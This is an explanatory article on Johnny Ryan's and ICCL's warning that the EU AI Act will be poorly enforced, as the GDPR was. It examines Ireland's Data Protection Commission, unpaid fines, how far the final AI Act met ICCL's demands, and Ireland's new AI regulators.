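# Johnny Ryan's warning that the EU AI Act will go unenforced like the GDPR

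## What does Ryan say went wrong with the GDPR, and why does he expect the AI Act to follow?

Johnny Ryan is an Irish campaigner for the enforcement of technology law. He directs Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin. He used to work in the industry he now criticises. According to ICCL, he held senior roles in online advertising, media and technology. ITPro reported in *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* that one of these was chief policy and industry relations officer at Brave, which makes a web browser. Ryan argues that the European Union writes ambitious laws for technology companies and then fails to enforce them, and that the AI Act will go unenforced like the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data.

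The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It limits what organisations may do with information about people and gives people rights over that information, such as the right to see it or have it erased. Each member state, rather than a single European body, enforces the law through an independent data protection authority. These authorities can investigate, issue reprimands and fines, and order a company to change what it does with data. Ryan considers these orders the law's most powerful tool.

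### How a cross-border case reaches a decision

Large technology firms operate in every member state, and the GDPR gives one national regulator the leading role over each of them. A case passes through these steps:

1. Someone complains to a data protection authority, usually the one at home. An authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.
2. The case goes to the lead authority, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).
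3. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision. In Ireland it may instead broker an "amicable resolution" between the complainant and the company, after which Irish law treats the complaint as withdrawn.
4. The other authorities concerned see the draft and can object to it.
5. If the authorities cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which the heads of all the national authorities sit. The Board votes, and the lead authority must carry out the result.

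Zhou (2025) traces one case through to the fine in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a student working paper from Stanford Law School. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta rewrote its terms of service and argued that users who accepted them had entered a contract, which gave it a legal basis for advertising based on their behaviour. The DPC accepted this argument in its draft decision. Other regulators objected, the Board overruled the DPC, and the DPC then fined Meta €390 million. The other regulators could object only because the DPC had sent them a draft. A lead authority that sends no draft can hold up enforcement for the whole EU, and most of Ryan's complaint about Ireland is about this.

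The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and allows high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, only if they meet strict requirements. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, enforce most of it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

### The argument of May 2023

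Ryan made his case in an essay for The Economist in the week of the GDPR's fifth anniversary, before the EU's institutions had agreed the text of the AI Act. He wrote that the GDPR had given regulators formidable powers, including the power to raid companies, and that they had a combined budget of more than €330 million. Yet most of the enforcement decisions confirmed at EU level were reprimands or amicable settlements.

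Ryan puts part of the blame on national regulators, above all Ireland's. Under what he calls the "country of origin" principle, the country that hosts a company's European headquarters must police that company's use of data across the EU. Four of the world's five largest digital platforms by market value had their European headquarters in Ireland, but Ireland delivered few major decisions. The regulators also did not work well together. In January 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the European Data Protection Board to the EU's highest court. Ryan later explained that the commission sued because the other authorities had voted that it must investigate Meta's use of people's most intimate data.

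Ryan puts the rest of the blame on the European Commission, which has a duty to see that member states apply EU law and can sue them when they do not. He wrote that it had not done so over big technology firms and data, apart from a few cases about the independence of regulators, and that Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, resisted any suggestion of a problem. ICCL's *Europe's Wild West* (2021) records that ICCL wrote to Reynders in September 2021 urging action against Ireland. That November, ICCL (2021) complained to the European Ombudsman, who can make findings of maladministration. Meanwhile, the Commission was proposing new laws on competition, online content and AI. Ryan thought much of this legislation would have been unnecessary if regulators had enforced the GDPR vigorously.

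Ryan therefore predicted, "If the GDPR is any guide, these new laws will also be neglected." He asked the Commission to start taking member states to task, and asked that the AI Act leave less latitude to "feckless enforcers". He also saw companies repeating the tactics they had used against the GDPR. At a Commission event on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, a Meta representative spoke at length about how hard it is to design requests for users' consent, a tactic Ryan wrote that Meta had also used to blunt the GDPR.

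Ryan infers this from a single precedent. The Irish bottleneck depends on the GDPR's rule about who leads a case, so a law that divided the work differently might avoid it. The Commission's reluctance to sue governments, however, would affect any law that relies on governments to enforce it. Zhou's forecast is more mixed than Ryan's. Zhou thinks the GDPR's problems are likely to recur because the AI Act also relies heavily on national authorities, but that central supervision of general-purpose models and a focus on riskier systems may help.

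### Counting Ireland's decisions

Most of the essay's figures come from two ICCL reports. For the earlier one, *Europe's enforcement paralysis*, Ryan and Toner (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain counts from the database EU regulators use to refer cases to one another. They compared the number of draft decisions each authority had delivered with the number of cases it led. By May 2021, the DPC led 164 cross-border cases and had delivered four draft decisions, leaving 98% unresolved. Spain's regulator had delivered 41 draft decisions as a lead authority on a smaller budget (€15.8 million against Ireland's €19.1 million).

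Helen Dixon, then the Data Protection Commissioner, called the figure "completely meaningless". In The Irish Times' *Dixon defends data regulator from MEPs' attack* (December 2021), she said the DPC had handled 1,300 cross-border cases since the GDPR began to apply and had resolved more than 700. The DPC's annual report two months later listed 626 of 969 cross-border complaints as "concluded". Liam Herrick, ICCL's executive director, objected in a letter to Dixon, *Annual report and remarks on the occasion of its launch* (2022), that the report did not explain what "concluded" meant.

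Dixon's figures covered everything the DPC had closed, while Ryan and Toner counted only drafts that had gone to the other regulators. Most of the difference comes from complaints closed by amicable resolution. In ICCL's *Application of the GDPR and meeting with LIBE Committee* (2022), a letter to the Irish parliament's justice committee, Herrick cited DPC statistics showing that it had settled 86% of 634 cross-border complaints this way and that most or all of them concerned the same ten companies. The Board's guidelines advise against such settlements where further violations are likely, because an agreement with one user doesn't help others whose data the company handles in the same way.

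Herrick also conceded in his letter that the data had some weaknesses. The database may include inactive cases, or cases for which regulators have not yet decided which of them will lead, and nobody records how often this happens. But the database showed roughly half as many unresolved Irish cases as the number of open complaints the DPC itself counted, so it does not seem to have inflated the backlog. The committee's own report had used the same kind of figures, and the DPC challenged that too. According to the Irish Examiner's *Data protection watchdog in dispute with Dáil committee over 'inaccurate data'*, the DPC told the committee that the report contained "a number of inaccuracies", and the committee replied that it was "satisfied" with how it had produced the report.

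Speakers at a committee hearing in September 2022 also defended the DPC by saying that Irish law slows it down in ways that Spanish law does not slow Spain's regulator. ICCL answered that the Irish statute lets the DPC choose whether to attempt a settlement, and requires a draft decision on every cross-border complaint that has not been withdrawn.

Ryan and Toner's measure is the better one for judging whether the GDPR has changed how large firms behave, because a decision can order a company to change its conduct towards everyone. But the 98% figure is harsh. It dates from three years into the law and counts a case opened the month before the same as one from 2018. The comparison with Spain also counts a draft decision about a small firm the same as one about Meta.

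For the second report, *5 years* (2023), Ryan looked at what happened once Irish drafts did reach the other regulators. He compared the Board's register of final decisions with its list of binding decisions and found that the Board had overruled 75% of the DPC's investigation decisions, each time to demand tougher measures. The Board had overruled only one other country's regulator, in one case. After the Board recategorised a decision in its register at the end of May 2023, ICCL corrected the share to 67% on the report's page. One decision could change the share by eight points because the DPC had only eight such decisions at the time of publication, after five years. Across the EU, 63% of the 160 enforcement measures registered by late 2022 were reprimands. There were 50 compliance orders and 29 fines, by ICCL's corrected count.

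Ryan also changed his explanation between the two reports. In 2021 he and Toner complained that data protection authorities were underfunded and had too few technical investigators. By 2022 the combined budget of Europe's authorities had reached €337.6 million, about double the 2016 figure, and Ireland's authority had one of the five largest budgets. In the later report, Ryan wrote that a lack of funding did not appear to be the primary cause. If he is right, more money and staff alone would not ensure that the AI Act is enforced.

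Dixon rejected this report too. On Irish television on 22 May 2023, she did not accept that other authorities had "overruled" her office, and said of the figure, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic". ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023) replied that the GDPR's dispute procedure produces a binding decision that replaces the lead authority's own. "Overruled" seems a fair word, and an example of such a decision was in the news that day.

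### Fines levied and fines paid

The example was a €1.2 billion fine on Meta for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, the largest GDPR penalty up to then. Ireland had also imposed more in total fines than any other country, which makes its regulator hard to call idle. Its penalties came to €2.86 billion by January 2024, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper cited in the Law Society's *Ireland's DPC tops table on GDPR fines* (2024). They included €405 million against Instagram, €345 million against TikTok and €225 million against WhatsApp, as listed in the Fiscal Council's *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024).

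Ryan answers that even €1.2 billion matters little to a company that had made a net profit of more than $23 billion the year before, and that the DPC acted "under duress from other European regulators". The second point is accurate for the Meta fine. The DPC had thought it enough to order a suspension of the transfers, and it imposed a fine only because the Board instructed it to, according to the text of the final decision, as reported in The Irish Times' *Meta headline obscures a deeper conflict*. The €390 million fine also followed a Board ruling against the DPC's draft. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, makes the same charge in *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU's fightback* (2025).

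Very little of the money has arrived. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) used figures released under freedom of information law to compare what the DPC had levied in each year with what companies had paid by January 2026:

| Year of fine | Levied | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | just over €1 billion | €17 million |
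| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | more than €530 million | €125,000 |

The DPC replied that most of these cases were under appeal in the Irish courts, and that it cannot legally collect a fine until the appeal is over. It considered none of the fines uncollectable. Many of the cases depended on a WhatsApp case before the EU's Court of Justice. By September 2026 the total levied had grown to about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million (less than half of one per cent), according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

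The DPC cannot shorten the appeals, so the unpaid share of fines is poor evidence that the regulator is timid. It better supports Ryan's wider claim that the GDPR deters large companies less than its headline penalties suggest. WhatsApp was fined in August 2021 and more than four years later had still not had to pay.

Ryan also criticises Ireland for being slow. He wrote *Ireland is big tech's lapdog* for the Irish Examiner shortly before Ireland took over the presidency of the Council of the EU on 1 July 2026. In it, he said the DPC's chairperson had admitted that Ireland had not completed a single EU inquiry into Google or its subsidiaries, apart from amicable resolutions on trivial issues. He acknowledged that the DPC had once acted quickly, against Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok, but said it then accepted a settlement that appeared to have collapsed.

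The statement about Google went out of date within three months. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined the company €403 million over its handling of location data and gave it six months to bring its processing into line with the law. The DPC does not appear to have acted under duress, since it opened the inquiry on its own initiative and thanked its fellow regulators for their cooperation. *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), a commentary in the Irish press, treated the fine as a success. But the decision came more than six and a half years after the DPC began the inquiry in February 2020, following complaints from consumer organisations that dated back to 2018. It covers conduct that ended in the month the inquiry opened.

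MLex's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026* reported that one of the three commissioners who now run the DPC had said the Google case should be finished in 2026, along with other old inquiries. On 13 November the DPC followed the Google case with an €11 million fine and a compliance order against MTCH, the company behind the dating app Tinder, over users' requests to see their data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* (2026). Like the earlier penalties, both fines become payable only once a court confirms them.

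## What flaws did ICCL find in the AI Act's design, and did the final law fix them?

Ryan was comparing the AI Act with the GDPR more than a year before his essay in The Economist. On 15 February 2022, he and Kris Shrishak, ICCL's technology fellow, wrote to the European Commission about its draft of the Act. Their letter, ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), is more technical than the essay and makes specific demands that can be checked against the law the EU adopted in 2024.

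The draft let most providers of high-risk systems check their own products before release. The Commission thought this could be reasonable if combined with "strong ex-post enforcement", meaning checks and penalties once a product is on the market. Shrishak and Ryan replied that the draft lacked this. Enforcement would fall to national market surveillance authorities, which already check the safety of products such as toys under a 2019 EU regulation and decide for themselves what to investigate, based on risk.

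### Four problems for the regulators

Shrishak and Ryan expected these authorities to face four problems, and wrote that many of them repeated problems with GDPR enforcement. AI systems are opaque, as the Commission had conceded in 2021, so it was unclear how an authority could investigate bias, manipulation or fake content. The authorities would have too few staff and would struggle to recruit experts. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, and ICCL feared they would pick states whose authorities were lax or short of resources.

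The staffing figure came from the Commission's explanatory memorandum, which estimated that each member state might need 1 to 25 full-time posts, or 27 to 675 across all 27 states. Shrishak and Ryan called this far too small but did not say how many posts would be enough. Ryan's later view of GDPR funding also suggests that staffing is less decisive.

Others also worried about recruitment. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, suggested that states set up a "competence center" of AI experts inside an existing regulator, but expected technical posts to be hard to fill. Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform think tank, pointed out that even private companies in the EU struggle to find workers who understand AI.

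The worry about forum-shopping is weaker because the AI Act has no lead authority. The state that hosts an authorised representative gains no control over cases elsewhere, and each authority can act against systems sold on its own market. The choice of state still matters somewhat in practice, since the representative must keep the system's technical documents ready for inspection.

Shrishak and Ryan also doubted whether product law was the right framework for protecting fundamental rights at all. The final Act kept that framework.

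### What the final law changed

ICCL published proposed amendments on 1 April 2022 to go with the letter. Two years later the final Act gave regulators most of the powers ICCL wanted, but it gave the public few ways to make regulators use them.

| What ICCL wanted | What the final Act provides | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff with the right skills | "Adequate" resources and expertise, but no minimum number | 70 | Partly met |
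| Expert support at EU level | A scientific panel that national authorities can consult | 68 | Met |
| Less self-assessment by providers | Most providers still assess their own systems | 6, 43 | Not met |
| Every AI system in a public database | Most high-risk systems, and those that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | 49 | Partly met |
| Reports of all incidents and near-misses | Reports of serious incidents only | 73 | Not met |
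| Complaints with deadlines and legal standing | Anyone may complain, without deadlines or standing | 85 | Partly met |
| A right for individuals to sue | No new right | None | Not met |
| A right for representative organisations to sue | Collective actions by approved consumer organisations | 110 | Partly met |
| Unannounced and remote inspections | Both | 74 | Met |

The final Act comes closest to ICCL's wishes on inspections. Shrishak and Ryan had complained that the draft gave authorities much weaker powers than the 2019 regulation does for other products. That regulation lets authorities enter premises, inspect without notice and reverse-engineer a product to find evidence. The complaint was probably overstated, because the Commission's draft already relied on the 2019 regulation as its core framework, according to the legal commentary *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in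 the Union market* (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025). Article 74 of the final Act adds that authorities may carry out unannounced inspections and reverse-engineering remotely. ICCL had asked for remote inspections because inspectors may not need physical access to examine some AI systems.

Article 74 also addresses opacity, at least on paper. Authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test it, where they need this for their work. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the provider's documents and data have not settled the question. The Commission's draft had not required them to try those tests first.

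Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou think these powers address a known difficulty, but that their effect depends largely on how easily authorities can use them. Companies including Microsoft and Google had objected that such access threatened their trade secrets, so disputes over what is "necessary" seem likely. The powers cover only high-risk systems. Fake content and manipulation mostly fall under the Act's labelling duties and bans, for which authorities have only the general powers of the 2019 regulation.

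Article 70 requires each state to give its authorities adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. States must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years. But each state judges for itself whether its resources are adequate, and a similar requirement in the GDPR did not prevent the shortages Ryan and Toner described in 2021.

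The Act also protects regulators' independence less strongly than the GDPR does. The GDPR requires regulators to act with "complete independence", while Article 70 of the AI Act requires only that authorities exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Member states must appoint a data protection authority, or a body that meets equivalent conditions, only for certain sensitive uses such as policing, border control and justice.

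### Providers still check themselves

The final law moved further from what ICCL wanted on self-assessment. Providers still assess their own compliance for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, except for some biometric systems. Article 6(3), which was not in the Commission's draft, also lets a provider conclude that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and, under Article 49, register the system in an EU database.

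Registration at least lets authorities see which providers have exempted themselves. ICCL had wanted every AI system in the database so the public could scrutinise them too. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database, only certain national authorities will see high-risk systems in some security-related areas. In July 2026 the EU also shortened the entries for exempted systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act. Providers no longer have to summarise in the database why they consider a system exempt, although authorities can still request the full assessment.

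The final Act changed little in the rules on reporting incidents. ICCL had objected that providers needed to report a serious incident only after establishing a causal link to their AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider could therefore avoid reporting by finding another explanation, especially where the AI was one part of a larger system. Article 73 keeps this test. It also keeps the draft's outer limit of 15 days, which Shrishak and Ryan did not mention. The limit runs from when the provider or the user learns of the incident, and is shorter for deaths and some other cases. Shrishak and Ryan also wanted companies to report near-misses so that others could learn from them, but the Act does not require this.

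### Complaints without a right to an answer

ICCL asked for a formal right to complain, deadlines for authorities to act, and standing for complainants in the procedure. Article 85 provides only the right to complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority. This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because an organisation such as ICCL can complain without representing an affected person. But the authority need only take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes individual complaints as "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with how little a complainant can demand.

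The Act does not give individuals a right to sue a provider either. According to recital 170, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, EU and national law already provide effective remedies. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, contrast the Act with the GDPR, under which someone dissatisfied with a regulator's handling of a complaint can sue the regulator in a national court. But they add that courts may find that some of the Act's provisions have direct effect, which would let people rely on them in national proceedings.

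Approved consumer organisations can also sue companies whose breaches of the AI Act harm consumers collectively, because the EU added the Act to the laws covered by its directive on representative actions. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to count as a consumer, and would probably have to rely on discrimination law or the GDPR.

### A hiring tool sold from Dublin

An example shows where ICCL's comparison with the GDPR holds. Suppose a firm in Dublin sells software that ranks job applicants to employers in Ireland, Germany and Spain, and applicants in Germany complain that it marks down women. The firm cannot exempt the software from the high-risk rules because evaluating applicants counts as profiling, which the Act always treats as high-risk in the areas it lists. The requirements for hiring tools apply only from 2 December 2027, so no such case can arise before then.

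If the complaint were about how the firm itself handled personal data under the GDPR, the German regulator would normally pass it to the lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and wait for a draft decision. The German regulator could take urgent measures in Germany on its own only in exceptional circumstances, and for up to three months.

Under Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act, Germany's market surveillance authority does not have to wait for Ireland:

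1. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the tool complies with the Act. Where it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must cooperate with the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body.
2. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond Germany, the authority informs the Commission and the other states. The firm must then correct the tool everywhere it sells it in the EU.
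3. If the firm does not comply, the authority can restrict or ban the tool on the German market, and must notify the Commission and the other states.
4. The Commission and the other national authorities have three months to object. If none does, the German measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures on their own markets.
5. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure is justified. If so, all states must follow it. If not, Germany must lift it.

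The Spanish or Irish authority could start the same procedure. The main exception is that the AI Office in Brussels would supervise a tool that the firm built on its own general-purpose model.

The German ban therefore stands if the other authorities do nothing, whereas under the GDPR, inaction by other authorities can hold up a case.

Germany would still depend on Ireland for some evidence. A German inspector cannot simply enter an office in Dublin, so the German authority would have to ask its Irish counterpart for help. Remote inspection might reduce this dependence. According to Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, the word "remotely" seems to let an authority inspect a firm in another country, but neither the article nor the recitals explain it. If courts read the word narrowly, a slow authority in the firm's home state could again delay cases, although it could not block them entirely.

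### Which GDPR failures could return

The AI Act's structure thus avoids the bottleneck that Ryan criticises most in the GDPR. One active regulator in a large market could do much to make up for passive ones elsewhere, since its findings can lead to corrections across the EU. But this works only if at least one authority has the staff and the will to take on a difficult case. Because all 27 states can act, each may leave expensive investigations to the others.

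Uneven enforcement is therefore still likely. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) reports that researchers expect it because most enforcement remains decentralised. At the time, the Commission had listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states. Complainants also have less power than under the GDPR to push a reluctant authority to act. Companies can challenge fines in national courts, so the long delays in collecting GDPR fines could recur.

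Meyers also expects the AI Act to repeat the GDPR's problems. While Ryan fears that regulators will do too little, Meyers fears that a "bewildering combination of authorities" will interpret the law differently, fight over who is responsible and make poor decisions because they lack expertise. He also warns that turning the Act's requirements into practical obligations could become disproportionate and burden innovative firms. He suggests that states either put enforcement in a single body, as Spain planned, or create a quick way to resolve conflicting decisions.

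The Commission's power to rule on disputed bans partly addresses this, but it does not settle every disagreement about fines or the meaning of the rules. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou criticise the Act for offering no concrete framework for cooperation between authorities. Even within one country, it can be unclear which authority is responsible. If a German bank used the Dublin firm's hiring tool, a broad reading of recital 158 would put the financial regulator in charge because a bank is using the system. But Article 74 refers to AI used "in direct connection with" financial services, which probably does not include hiring staff.

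## Are national AI regulators ready and independent, above all in Ireland?

Any national authority can act against an AI system on its own market, so the AI Act can work even if some authorities are passive, as long as a few are able and willing to take on a large company. ICCL's staff argue that many authorities are not able, because governments have appointed them late and given them too little money and expertise. Ryan goes further and argues that big technology firms have captured the Irish state, so that it serves the companies it is supposed to police. More money could help a weak regulator, but it would do little about capture.

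Most of the work on regulators' weakness comes from Kris Shrishak, now a senior fellow at ICCL Enforce, and Joe O'Brien, ICCL's executive director. Ryan himself makes the argument about regulatory capture.

### ICCL's warnings to the Irish government

When the Irish government was consulting in July 2024 on which bodies should enforce the AI Act, Shrishak wrote in ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) that Ireland was losing credibility as the EU's major technology regulator through its "lethargic enforcement of the GDPR", and that the Act offered a chance to change this. He suggested that existing product safety authorities should check AI in the products they already cover. A central authority "such as the Data Protection Commission" would enforce the bans and the rules for most other high-risk uses, except in finance and in sectors that already had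 a market surveillance authority. The central authority would also employ technical experts to help the other regulators.

ICCL wanted to give this work to the DPC, a regulator it had criticised for years, because it thought the alternatives were less qualified. According to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025), ICCL said that the DPC was the only regulator identified so far with a mandate covering fundamental rights. Shrishak also wanted a different culture from the one ICCL saw in GDPR enforcement. He wrote that regulators should be "investigative and sceptical", and that staff who help companies test new products should be separate from those who enforce the law.

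The Irish government published a list of authorities in March 2025, but the list did not show which of them would enforce the Act's bans, which had applied since 2 February. On 3 July, Shrishak wrote to Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, about a complaint that ICCL could not file because no Irish authority was competent to receive it. In ICCL's *Market Surveillance Authorities for Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2025), he said that ICCL had material indicating that TikTok's recommender systems, which choose the videos users see, significantly harm children. He thought this triggered the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The material came from a lawsuit by fourteen US state attorneys general.

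The letter does not establish that TikTok broke the law. Ireland had until 2 August to appoint its authorities, and the AI Act itself created the enforcement gap by applying the bans six months before states had to have anyone to enforce them.

Later that month, ICCL published a survey of the nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, including the Ombudsman for Children, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and the DPC. From August 2026 they would be able to request documents about high-risk systems and ask market surveillance authorities to test those systems. The DPC and the electoral commission did not reply. None of the other seven had received extra money for this work, and Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers* reported that the government had told some of them it did not intend to provide any.

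ICCL carried out the survey a year before the new powers began, so the bodies' lack of money then is weak evidence that they will be unready. The government's statement that no money would follow is more worrying. The bodies have more time than ICCL expected, because the EU has since postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems to December 2027.

In October 2025, O'Brien and Shrishak appeared before the Irish parliament's committee on AI. The government was planning a national AI office inside the enterprise department. According to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*, ICCL wanted an independent body similar to the DPC, with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts. At the same session, the human rights commission asked for ring-fenced funding over several years, as the Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025)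 reported. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, had previously run ICCL, so the two organisations' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the committee also wanted to avoid conflicts of interest between the state's own use of AI and its support for AI regulators, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*.

### What Ireland set up

Ireland legally designated its AI authorities on 29 July 2025, four days before the deadline, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026). It chose a "distributed model", in which existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. The Law Society Gazette's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025) put the number of authorities at 15 in September 2025, and an Irish Times editorial (2026) gave the same number in August 2026.

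Some of the 15 are established regulators, such as the DPC, the Central Bank and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Law Society Gazette's *Big news day for AI regulatory framework* also lists two government ministers and the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health services. Product safety law often gives such work to government departments, but this is awkward for AI because the enterprise minister's department also promotes AI to businesses, and a health service may be a large user of the systems it has to check.

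The authorities also needed a national law to give them enforcement powers. The government published an outline in February 2026. ICCL welcomed it and, according to Irish Legal News' *More details about Irish implementation of EU AI Act*, said it included most of ICCL's 2024 recommendations. Parliament then moved quickly. The government published the full Bill in June, the lower house passed it by the end of the month, and the president signed it on 21 July, almost a year after the date by which states were supposed to be able to enforce the bans. Lynch and Davis note that the committee examining the outline had still not published its report when the lower house was due to begin its debate.

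The new law fills the gap that Shrishak described in his letter about TikTok. According to *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Matheson, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority or to the new AI Office of Ireland. Authorities can enter premises, seize evidence and issue a notice prohibiting a practice they suspect the Act bans.

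Fines take longer. An officer must notify the company, consider its reply, and get the authority's consent before referring the case to an independent adjudicator. The adjudicator decides whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay, but the authority can refuse to adopt the finding. A reluctant authority can therefore stop a case before or after adjudication. The company has 28 days to appeal to the High Court, and if it doesn't, the authority must still ask the court to confirm the decision. This resembles the system that has left most of Ireland's GDPR fines uncollected for years.

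### The AI Office of Ireland

The AI Office of Ireland largely has the legal status ICCL wanted. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as an "independent statutory body". Burke had earlier promised a "strong, independent institution" in the department's *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026).

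The minister still appoints the office's chief executive and seven-member board. The first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and has also worked for the regulators of utilities and of health and social care professionals. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland* lists a board that includes an official from the enterprise department, two people with senior AI jobs at companies (one at the image library Shutterstock), and professors of law and computing. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) makes the chief executive accountable to parliamentary committees, so the office has some oversight from outside the department.

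The office is mainly a coordinator. It is the contact point for the Commission and the public, helps the 15 authorities work together and gives them access to technical expertise. The Irish law firms Matheson and William Fry disagreed about whether it would have its own enforcement powers. Matheson reported that the minister planned to make it a market surveillance authority through secondary legislation, while William Fry wrote that it would no longer hold that status. The department did not mention such a role in its July announcement. ICCL had wanted a central body that could take cases itself.

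The office also started small. The government set aside €1.4 million in its 2026 budget to establish it, according to eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report*. That was less than a tenth of the DPC's 2021 budget. The office had only a "skeleton staff" while the government was still preparing its founding law, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*.

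The office has to promote innovation as well as coordinate enforcement. Kitson (2026), in *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*, reported that the 2027 budget included funding for the office to encourage AI literacy and adoption. An office can do both jobs, but a small one will have to divide its few experts' time between them.

The best evidence for ICCL's concern about resources is that the government dropped a plan to fund the other authorities through a levy on the companies they regulate. The levy was in the government's outline of February 2026, but Matheson found that it was missing from the Bill, and that Burke told the upper house the authorities would rely on their existing budget arrangements. They may still receive larger budgets in future years, but they will have to compete for them with everything else the government funds.

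### Other member states

Ireland was ahead of much of the EU. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study on AI-Regulation.com, surveyed all 27 member states a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline. Thirteen had not announced any authorities, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden, and 21 had not yet put forward a law to implement the Act. French government bodies were reportedly arguing over who should get which powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still reviewing a draft law. In Germany, an early election had slowed work.

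Marcelin found that most states were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. This supports ICCL's claim that governments were late, but it is weak evidence of how capable the authorities are now. A state may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, and a listed authority may have nobody who can examine an AI system. Readiness can also change quickly. Ireland got both its enforcement law and the head of its AI office in July.

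### Ryan's argument that Ireland is captured

Ryan wrote in the Irish Examiner about Ireland's six-month presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The country that holds the presidency chairs most of the Council's meetings, and Ryan argued that the chair in effect controls the pace of negotiations and can let some subjects slide. He wrote that big technology firms had captured Ireland's state and economy, and that the country should therefore recuse itself from all negotiations on technology and "digital sovereignty", the EU's effort to depend less on foreign technology.

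Ryan's first piece of evidence is Ireland's dependence on tax from these companies. Three US firms paid almost half of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, and in 2022 the country collected almost five times as much corporate tax per person as France or Germany. This dependence gives Ireland a strong reason to keep the companies happy, but it does not show that officials have weakened enforcement to do so. Low taxes are also a large part of why the companies came, so stricter regulation might not drive them away.

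The second is a leaked Facebook memo about Ireland's previous presidency in 2013, when the EU was negotiating the GDPR. Facebook executives met Enda Kenny, then Ireland's prime minister, to complain about the proposed rules. According to the memo, they left believing that Kenny would use Ireland's "significant influence" as president to help achieve a "positive outcome". The memo is good evidence that Facebook lobbied Kenny and thought it had succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of what Kenny promised and weaker still of what Ireland then did.

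Ryan also writes that Ireland used that presidency to push for the rule that made the DPC the lead authority for so many large companies. Ireland may have done so, but the Commission had already included a lead authority in its original GDPR proposal in January 2012, a year before the Irish presidency began.

Ryan's third example is Niamh Sweeney, the newest of the three data protection commissioners and formerly Meta's senior lobbyist in Ireland. He objects to both her background and how the government recruited her. He writes that the only technology expert on the selection panel was a lawyer for big technology firms, and that the criteria favoured general skills such as "managing relationships" over the ability to investigate. He adds that nobody checked whether Sweeney was bound by an agreement not to criticise Meta. He also points out that Helen Dixon, the former commissioner, has joined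 a law firm that represents Meta against the DPC.

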